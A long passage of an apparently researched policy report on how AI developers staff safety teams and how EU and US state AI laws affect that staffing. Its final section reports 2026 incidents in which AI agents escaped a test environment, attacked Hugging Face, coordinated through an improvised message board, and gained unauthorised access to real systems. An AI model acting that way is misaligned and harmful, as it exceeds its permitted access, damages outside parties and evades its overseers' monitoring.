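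The Commission's preliminary findings against other platforms also concerned matters other than staffing. It found that Meta and TikTok had given researchers too little access to public data, and that Meta's procedures for reporting illegal posts and appealing decisions fell short, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In July 2026 it objected to the settings on children's TikTok accounts, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

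US authorities explicitly told HSBC that it employed too few qualified people, but platforms received no comparable warning in any of these decisions. The Commission also enforces the EU's rules for AI models, so a finding that a platform broke the law by employing too few moderators would matter to AI developers too.

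## AI safety teams formed and dissolved without a legal duty

The Digital Services Act required platforms to publish how many moderators they employed, but AI developers had no legal duties on safety staff before 2025. Their decisions up to then are therefore the closest available evidence of how they staff safety work without such duties. Most of this evidence comes from journalists, former employees and recruitment posts, so the dates are more reliable than the staff numbers.

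### OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

More researchers resigned from OpenAI that summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) names ten people who left, including the co-founder John Schulman. It cites an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, that the number of employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, but the ten named departures make a large fall credible.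 A spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record without offering a different figure.

Kokotajlo described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" while the company shifted its focus to products. His doubts had begun before November 2023. That month, the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Kokotajlo also complained that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research the company published.

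The resignations reduced OpenAI's safety staff, but the dissolution may not have, because Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining researchers had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. His figure of 30 also leaves out employees who worked on the safety of current models. OpenAI's total safety staff could therefore have grown in 2024 while the group working on future systems halved. A tally from September 2025 lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, close to Kokotajlo's 16, which weakly suggests that this group had not recovered a year later.

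Altman announced another team, Mission Alignment, on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", a job he said would serve the same mission. Despite its name, the team may have done little technical safety research. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described its job as explaining OpenAI's mission to the public and employees. If so, some or all of the seven were never safety staff.

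Joaquin Quiñonero Candela ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with catastrophic risks, for less than a year. He then moved to an OpenAI team that develops healthcare uses of AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind's founders started the company in 2010, and it has had an AGI safety team since 2016. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to the time they wrote. Together these increases come to:

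1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90

The team therefore nearly doubled in under two years. In a comment under the LessWrong version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a co-author put the team's size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundary. That range excludes people who work on the safety of present-day models. Combined with the growth rate, it implies that the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023 and added 14 to 24. The post does not give the company's total staff, so company growth could explain some of the increase.

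In early 2025 Google DeepMind published a recruitment post by Rohin Shah, one of its safety team's leaders, rejecting the idea that developers fund safety research to ward off regulation. Shah pointed out that DeepMind's founders cared about AGI safety in 2010, when showing interest in it could harm a researcher's career. This is good evidence that conviction led to the team's creation, but weaker evidence about what drove growth in 2023 and 2024, when governments were discussing rules and AI products were selling well. Shah was also trying to attract applicants who care about safety, but he admitted that not everyone with a say at the company took the subject seriously and that more urgent work constantly got in the way.

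Competition for researchers limited the team's growth. Shah said its biggest shortage by far was people, and he guessed that a small percentage increase in staff would achieve about ten times as much as the same increase in computing power. Much of his post answers applicants' worries about bureaucracy, poor software and access to computers. Farquhar and Shah (2026) report in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that former members of the team now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers with these options can leave an employer that loses interest in their work.

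By 2026 the team's size had become a poor measure of how many people worked on safety at Google. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team used to do much of the work under Google's safety framework, but that this work is now spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". Counting only the original team would miss those people, just as counting only JPMorgan's compliance department missed most of the bank's control staff.

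Shah and Farquhar's team also used to avoid working on the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works with Gemini's developers to put its research into practice. For example, it has helped build tools that detect misuse from a model's internal activity and tools that monitor the AI agents Google uses internally. Google would find it harder to cut people whose work its products depend on. But the first AI laws had taken effect by the time the team made this change, so operational need may not be the only reason for it.

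The size of Anthropic's early safety teams is harder to establish. Evan Hubinger's project on a deceptive model shows the company was doing alignment research by July 2023. In early 2025, Shah thought Anthropic probably had a much larger safety team than Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's team, before people began to leave, had been about the same size as his own. These are a competitor's guesses, but the one about OpenAI fits Kokotajlo's figure of 30.

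### xAI

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, two sources told the Washington Post (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*). The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as the use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons. OpenAI and other competitors had dozens of people on similar teams. A broader count for xAI would include other senior employees who oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour, and the safety teams at the social network X. The teams at X found it hard to work out whom at xAI to contact.

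Cost is unlikely to explain why the team was so small. xAI employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's answers to improve the model. They probably earned much less than safety researchers, but a company that could pay hundreds of them could have afforded more than three researchers. According to Siddiqui and colleagues' sources, xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had different priorities. He was pressing staff to make Grok more popular and championed a new measure of how many seconds users spent talking to it.

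Former xAI employees disagree about who resisted safety work. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024, sued the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected it. Kim says that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* cites a former employee who said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model.

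No court has tested Kim's claims, and the other account is anonymous. Musk and Ba may also have had different kinds of safety in mind, since a manager can want tests for weapons risks and still oppose limits on sexual images. But in both accounts, a senior figure chose not to give safety work more support.

Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving xAI. Ba, who had led both research and safety, followed in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). By then the company was recruiting for its safety team after a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok.

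### Whether the companies were anticipating the law

Developers hired safety staff before any law required it, but they may have done so because they expected a law. This is the main objection to the argument that early hiring shows such laws are unnecessary. In 2023 leading US developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Governments were considering binding rules at the time. A company might have hired early in the hope that visible safety work would persuade them to regulate lightly, or to avoid a rush before a deadline.

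Farquhar and Shah write that their team at Google DeepMind tries to "anticipate governance" and to develop the technical methods that future rules would need, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. They add that this is not most of the team's work.

Such work can also help bring about rules. Kokotajlo recalled a 2022 plan in which developers would test for long-term risks and promise to act on the results, and lawmakers could then use this as a model for legislation. In September 2023 companies began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have one. The safety staff who wrote the early frameworks may therefore have helped cause the law, even though the dates alone could suggest that companies hired them in expectation of it.

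Companies facing much the same prospect of regulation staffed their safety teams very differently. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, looked for nine elements in each framework. It found all nine in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but only six in xAI's, which lacked conditions for halting development, a plan to bring out a model's full capabilities during tests, and a schedule for testing. xAI had therefore promised less work, since testing takes labour, but this hardly accounts for the difference between three safety staff at xAI and dozens elsewhere.

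Shah and colleagues acknowledged that Google's first framework contained no firm commitments. They still tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and their team was growing quickly. A company's written promises are therefore a poor guide to how many safety staff it employs.

The comparison between companies can show how much anticipation mattered only under a strong assumption. Suppose that

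N = C + A

where N is the number of people on a company's safety team, C is the number it would employ if no law were in prospect, and A is the number it adds because it expects one. If A were the same at every company, it could not be more than three, because xAI's whole team was no larger. Anticipation would then explain very little of the hiring at the other developers. But A probably varies. Managers who care little about safety may also worry little about future laws, while a cautious company may prepare for both. xAI was also the youngest of the four companies and had had less time to build a team. The differences in staffing show that the prospect of a law was not enough to produce a large team, but Google DeepMind might still have hired fewer people without it.

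OpenAI's experience in 2024 also counts against anticipation of regulation as the main cause. In late August, California's legislature was about to hold its final vote on SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and which would have regulated the most powerful models. By then, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. If the company had employed them mainly to prepare for regulation, it would have had good reason to keep them that summer. However, they resigned, so OpenAI may have tried to keep them and failed.

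These companies would probably have employed some safety staff even without any prospect of a law, but a law might still be needed. A legal duty could have its largest effect on a company like xAI, which chose to employ very few safety staff, or on one whose priorities have changed.

### How long voluntary teams last

Google DeepMind has kept an AGI safety team for ten years, while OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. How much dissolving a team changes the number of safety staff depends on where its members go.

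| Change | What happened to the people | Effect on the number of safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, May 2024 | Both leaders resigned; some researchers moved to similar work elsewhere in the company | A fall because of resignations; none from the transfers to similar work |
| OpenAI's head of Preparedness changed jobs | He moved to healthcare applications | A loss of one until OpenAI filled the post |
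| OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, by February 2026 | All seven moved to other teams | A loss of between none and seven, depending on their old and new work |
| Three senior safety leaders left xAI, December 2025 | They announced their departures | A loss of three, at a company whose AI safety team had only two or three people for most of the year |

These cases probably make voluntary teams look less stable than they are, because journalists are more likely to report that a company closed a team than that it kept one. Conviction can also make a team less stable when a company's priorities change, since researchers who joined because they believed in the work have a reason to leave when they think their employer no longer does, as Leike's resignation shows.

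Transferring safety researchers to other teams can weaken safety work even if the number of safety staff stays the same. The Superalignment researchers who moved to other teams could continue similar projects, but they no longer had their own team led by the company's chief scientist. Their new managers might have other priorities and could later move them to product work without closing a team or announcing the change.

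## What AI laws require and how much staff time that takes

When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, no law required it to keep any safety staff. Safety laws in the European Union and California have since begun to apply to frontier developers, and laws in New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. These laws require developers to write safety frameworks, report on new models and incidents, handle employees' warnings and, in Illinois, prepare for audits. None of them sets a minimum number of staff for this work.

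The paperwork probably takes little staff time for a large developer. One estimate for the New York law is roughly one full-time employee in the first year. Testing takes much more labour, but the leading developers tested their models before any law required it.

### The four laws in December 2026

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), EU law covers developers that used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and California's law covers those that used at least ten times as many. California and New York place extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

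| Law | Developers covered | Start | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Those that used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model available in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver | Code since August 2025; enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Those that used at least 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties for large ones | January 2026 | In force |
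| New York's RAISE Act | Those that used more than 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties for large ones | 1 January 2027 | Registration open |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers; audits only for large ones | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers first proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only large developers face these fines, although smaller ones must also publish model reports and report incidents.

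Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. If AI developers respond to the size of penalties, as HSBC and TD Bank seem to have done, EU law gives them a much stronger reason to hire than the state laws do.

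The EU's detailed instructions are in the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Code is not binding, but signatories can follow it to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way.

Congress could still change developers' duties under state law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas that include audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*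 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. A developer that expected Congress to cancel the Illinois audits had little reason to hire staff for them in the summer but has more reason now.

### Which tasks are new

Developers were doing much of this work before the laws required it. In the RAISE Act, New York's lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers gave inconsistent or insufficient information. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the laws with the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Both cover creating and publishing safety frameworks, assessing risk and reducing it.

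| Task | Earlier voluntary practice | What the laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025 | Fines for not following it; yearly review |
| Model report | Leading developers published "system cards" with new models | Set contents; publication no later than release |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Leading developers ran them | In the EU Code, standards for time, staff and outside evaluators |
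| Incident reports | Companies chose what to disclose and when | Deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Some frameworks covered them | Summaries to California and New York, normally every three months |
| Employees' warnings | No such duty in the Seoul commitments | Anonymous channel and regular updates in California and Illinois |
| Audit of legal compliance | No legal duties to audit | Yearly outside audit in Illinois |

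California and New York now legally require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In 2024, a company that had promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons could quietly stop. Now the state can fine it for skipping a test it promised in its framework. The law doesn't create a job in this case, because the company already employed the tester, but it may prevent the company from cutting that job. The protection is limited because a company can still weaken its framework, though in New York it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

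Model reports should also need little extra staff at a company that already writes them. The RAISE Act accepts a system card that includes the required information, such as a summary of the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can also use much of the same text in several states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, whereas Kodama and Chen consider New York's more detailed. The RAISE Act asks developers to describe their methods "in detail", so one document written to New York's standard would probably satisfy both states. Adding together the hours estimated for each law could therefore count the same work twice.

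Developers also have deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives them 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has happened. Both states require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, developers have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

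The EU Code also requires follow-up reports at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident that took six months to resolve would require about eight reports, including an analysis of its root cause. Somebody also has to notice incidents at night and on weekends. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. But a company that already has a security team on call can assign the reporting to that team, so the deadlines alone may not create these jobs.

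Large developers have a new legal duty to summarise the risks from internal use of their models every three months. This may involve more than paperwork, because a company has to assess those risks before it can summarise the assessment. A company that already assesses models before employees use them only has to write a few extra pages each quarter.

California requires large developers to provide a channel through which certain employees can report dangers anonymously. Developers must also send each person who reports a danger monthly updates on the investigation. The text of California's law includes these updates, although *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, presents them as an Illinois addition. Illinois also requires quarterly summaries for directors and senior managers. New York has no whistleblower provisions. The staff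 time required depends on how many people use the channel, and a few serious complaints could take investigators longer than all the routine reports.

New York also requires large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. A company lists three contacts on the form, but they can all be lawyers it already employs.

The audits in Illinois are probably the largest new administrative task. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks both the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law. Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

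Outside audits create work for a company's own staff. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a senior manager will review test results before each release. Without an audit, holding the review may be enough. An auditor will want to see who attended, which results they saw and what they decided, so someone has to keep those records. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

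### Rules about staffing itself

The clearest rules on staffing are in the EU Code. Its eighth commitment covers who is responsible for severe risks and what resources they get. Signatories promise to give their risk management teams appropriate resources, keep those teams independent and reward them for estimating risk correctly. An appendix says teams that test models should have adequate staff, computing power and engineering support.

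The words "appropriate" and "adequate" let a company decide how many staff it needs, though a regulator can disagree. The European Commission could use the Code to object to a developer's staffing, as US authorities objected to HSBC's. Because the Code isn't binding, the Commission's strongest argument would be that a company with too few testers had failed to manage its risks as the AI Act itself requires.

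The Code recommends that testers have access to a new model for at least 20 business days before release, which allows a rough estimate of staffing. If, hypothetically, ten people spent all 20 days on one model, they would work 1,600 hours. Four such models a year would take 6,400 hours, or a little over three full-time jobs. The actual figure could be much higher, because testers also have to design the tests and study the results, or lower if a model resembles an earlier one.

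The Code also asks developers to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the new model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. This moves some of the work outside the company, but the developer's engineers still have to give the evaluators access and answer their questions. A count of the developer's safety staff would not include the evaluators.

### Developers without an earlier safety framework

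A law adds only the work that a company wasn't already doing:

added hours = hours the law requires − required hours already worked

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law requires 6,000 hours of work a year and that one employee works 2,000. A developer that already does 5,000 of the required hours would have to add half an employee, while one that does only 1,000 would have to add two and a half. The second developer may also have to develop tests and decide which results would stop a release, while the first can adapt its existing tests and criteria.

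xAI is closer to the second company. It had published a framework before SB 53 took effect, but it had promised less than its competitors and employed very few safety staff. To follow a framework as full as Google DeepMind's, xAI would probably have to hire.

But a company can reduce its compliance work by promising less in its safety framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the topics a framework must cover, such as how a developer sets its danger thresholds and secures its models, but they largely let the developer choose the thresholds. A detailed framework also carries more legal risk than a vague one, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own promises. One critic has complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy, which is consistent with this incentive.

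The state laws may therefore add less work at a careless company than the formula suggests, if regulators accept a document that promises little. New York, at least, plans to check the content of companies' frameworks as well as whether they are published. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help with that review, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU Code leaves companies less room to promise little because it sets standards for the testing itself.

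### How many hours the paperwork takes

The most specific estimate for one of these laws comes from a critic writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours one developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

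At 2,000 hours per employee, the first year would take

1,070 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.5 employees to 2,810 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 1.4 employees

and each later year 0.1 to 0.8. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as one report put it, even the highest figure is only 0.7% of them. It is 3–5% of the 30 to 50 people on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, but almost half of a three-person team like the one at xAI. The same law could therefore be trivial for one developer and a serious demand on another's safety staff.

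These hours are guesses by language models, and they vary widely. They are also based on a June 2025 draft that required outside audits, which the final law does not. Rinehart's figures cover all compliance work, including work that a careful developer already does, so they probably overstate the added paperwork at such a company.

Rinehart's estimates are far too low if they include testing, which the draft also required. In the example above, ten testers would use 1,600 hours on one model, and testing two models would exceed his highest figure. His range is best read as an estimate of the time spent on writing, filing and record-keeping.

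California's economists estimated that a different state law, on consumer privacy, would require 120 hours per company for risk assessments in the first year. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, they reached this figure after talking to people in the industry. They priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the hourly wages of office workers ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). That gives $6,768 per company.

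The privacy assessments cover up to 52,326 ordinary businesses, so 120 hours is a poor guide to the work at a frontier developer. The $56.40 hourly wage is also too low for AI researchers. But the method still gives a rough idea of cost: at that wage, Rinehart's highest figure comes to about $158,000, or 0.03% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. If staff cost ten times as much per hour, the total would be about 0.3% of that threshold.

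Rinehart had earlier compared language models' cost estimates for three AI bills with official ones. The models' estimates were often similar for initial costs but higher for later years, and he concluded that official projections may be too optimistic. Both sets of estimates were forecasts, so comparing them cannot show which was right. Timesheets from a developer that has complied with SB 53 for a year would be better evidence.

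JPMorgan's experience suggests that complying with detailed rules can take more labour than Rinehart's figures imply. About 500 people, roughly 0.2% of the bank's staff, worked on its plans for closing safely. The same share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be about 11 people. A bank's closure plan is probably much more complex than a safety framework, so 11 is more likely too high than too low for a single AI law.

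Complying with all laws, including tax, employment and privacy law, takes more staff than complying with AI laws alone. A paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) estimates that the average company spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. At Anthropic, that share would pay for about 71 employees on average wages. Most of their work would be unrelated to AI safety, but some might have compliance job titles, so growth in the number of people with those titles would be weak evidence for the effect of SB 53.

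### The dispute over the burden

Supporters of the RAISE Act have argued that it requires little. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, said it "will not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies and would stop any of them from gaining by cutting corners. In August 2025, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes cited the agreement by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to follow the EU Code as proof that developers could meet such duties (New York State Senate, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025).

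The signatures are good evidence that large developers considered the Code manageable, but weaker evidence that complying takes little staff time, because refusing to sign also creates work. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. If Bores is right that most companies have to change little, his law should also lead to little hiring at developers that already test their models.

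Rinehart objected to the quality of the work more than to its quantity. He asked why a company whose safety measures work should have to keep test records for five years, and he thought a model that had passed an audit shouldn't also have to meet a separate legal test of reasonableness. He thought the result could be compliance without better safety. His point about audits no longer applies to New York, but Illinois will have to show that its audits find more than missing documents. Old test records may still be useful to investigators if a model causes harm two years after its release.

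Industry groups complain more broadly about differences between state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a panel that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. This worry is reasonable for laws on age checks, which he used as an example. It is less so for the frontier laws, because few small businesses use 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and the heaviest state duties start at $500 million in revenue.

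CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the total depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers state AI laws in general and gives almost no indication of how many people a developer needs to comply with SB 53.

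Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A strong federal law could set one standard without removing the duties. It might save developers the time they spend comparing state rules, but it would save little of the time they spend on testing or on investigating incidents.

### Evidence of hiring

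A job advertisement that named SB 53 or the EU Code would be more direct evidence than any estimate of hours, because it would connect a post to a legal duty. Epoch AI's job-posting data cannot show this connection. Even such an advertisement would not prove that the law created the job, since a company may name a law when advertising a job it would have offered anyway. A company may also give a new legal duty to someone it already employs, which job advertisements would not show.

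Practical advice to developers points towards the second possibility. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from November 2026, recommends assigning the safety framework to the model safety, engineering, security and legal teams, along with designated managers. The leading developers had all of these teams before the law. If companies follow this advice, the law will mostly take up part of many people's time and create few dedicated posts. JPMorgan likewise gave some of the work on new banking rules to existing control staff.

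Regulators' requests for information could create more specialised jobs than routine reporting does. A lawyer can file a routine report, but answering questions about how a model behaved in a test also takes an engineer who knows the test. Meta, which did not sign the EU Code, may face more of these requests than its competitors. Comparing the companies' regulatory staff could show whether the requests lead to hiring, though Meta's other dealings with EU regulators would complicate the comparison.

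Some new jobs will be outside the developers. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state has also created an office to run the RAISE Act, and developers pay for it through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The law therefore makes companies fund safety-related work that is not included in their staff counts.

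Illinois' audits will also create demand for auditors with expertise in frontier models. People with that expertise are scarce, so some auditors may come from developers' own safety teams. The law could then increase the total number of people who work on AI safety while reducing the number at a particular developer, at least until the developer replaced those who left.

The timing of these laws will make it hard to tell what caused later hiring. New York's and Illinois' laws start on the same day, so if hiring rises in January 2027, it will be unclear which law contributed. EU enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, around the time that OpenAI moved engineers to security work after the Hugging Face attack. Records linking each post to a task would be more useful than monthly counts of new staff.

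### Compliance work that AI systems could do

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to take over much of the compliance work. They describe systems that would test a model, compile the results into a report, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that falling compliance costs would make that choice easier.

Under a proposal called an automatability trigger, lawmakers would pass a law now but delay its effect until AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a set level. This would reduce the risk of regulating too early and help small companies, which find compliance costs harder to bear. By design, such a law would create little routine office work, so it would affect staffing mainly through product changes and decisions that people still had to make.

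Some legal scholars expect larger savings. O'Keefe and Frazier cite Paul Ohm, who has argued that automation will bring the cost of most compliance close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves expect larger costs to remain, and their distinction between administrative and substantive costs helps explain why. An AI system might write a risk report in minutes, but if the report shows that a model helps people make weapons, the developer still has to fix the model or delay its release.

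Legal responsibility also gives companies a reason to keep people involved. New York's RAISE Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that published an AI-written report without checking it might struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. Relying on AI is a bigger problem when a model helps to test itself or a closely related model. New York counts certain cases of a model deceiving its developer as critical safety incidents, and a deceptive model could not be relied on to find them.

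Cheaper reports can also lead to more reports. In the invented example of defensive reporting by a bank, if automation cut the cost of a report from $200 to $2, the bank would file when the chance was as low as 1 in 5 million, instead of 1 in 50,000. AI developers might likewise report every odd result, and regulators would then need more staff, or AI systems of their own, to find the serious ones. O'Keefe and Frazier also want regulators to automate some of their work.

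Automating the paperwork may save a large developer only one or two jobs, because Rinehart's estimates suggest that few people are needed to do it. Automating testing could save more staff time, though a company might use that time to run more tests with the same people. Automation could also hide a law's effect on staffing from the start. If a law required 3,000 extra hours of work and AI systems did 2,500 of them, the company would need only a quarter of an employee for the rest, and its staff count would barely change.

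## Staffing changes after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a similar escape at Meta.

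By the summer of 2026, California's SB 53 was in force and the EU was due to start enforcing its rules. Legal duties are therefore a possible cause of any staffing change in those months, which they were not in the years before 2025.

### Engineers moved to security work

Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It published the figure on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post mainly about the July incidents. Anthropic says the effort began in early April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face, and most teams had finished by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless reported that the company "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were a response to the incidents.

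Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and the company was using many more autonomous agents internally. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

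The 150 engineers would be about 2.8% of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, and a larger share of the workforce it had in April. If each spent three months on the work (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no average), together they contributed:

150 × 3/12 = 37.5 years of labour

A permanent team of 38 would need a year to do as much work as the 150 engineers did. Yet a count of security staff could have included all 150 in May and would have included few of them in August. Some worked on reliability or privacy, so a narrow definition of safety staff would exclude them.

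On 16 July, OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reported that Anthropic was also looking for 32 safety and security specialists. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack five days later. The new Anthropic staff were to stop people from using Claude for weapons, cybercrime or fraud, which is a different problem from agents escaping a test. The incidents therefore probably did not prompt this hiring. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team was also recruiting that month, but it had been growing for years.

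Around August, OpenAI moved 25% of its production engineers to security work, which is a better example of a response to an accident. The percentage does not show how many people moved or how long they stayed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes substantial engineering work on security but gives no staff numbers.

### Monitoring and human review

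OpenAI had people on duty who could have stopped the agents earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. They decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A larger team with the same instructions might well have made the same decision.

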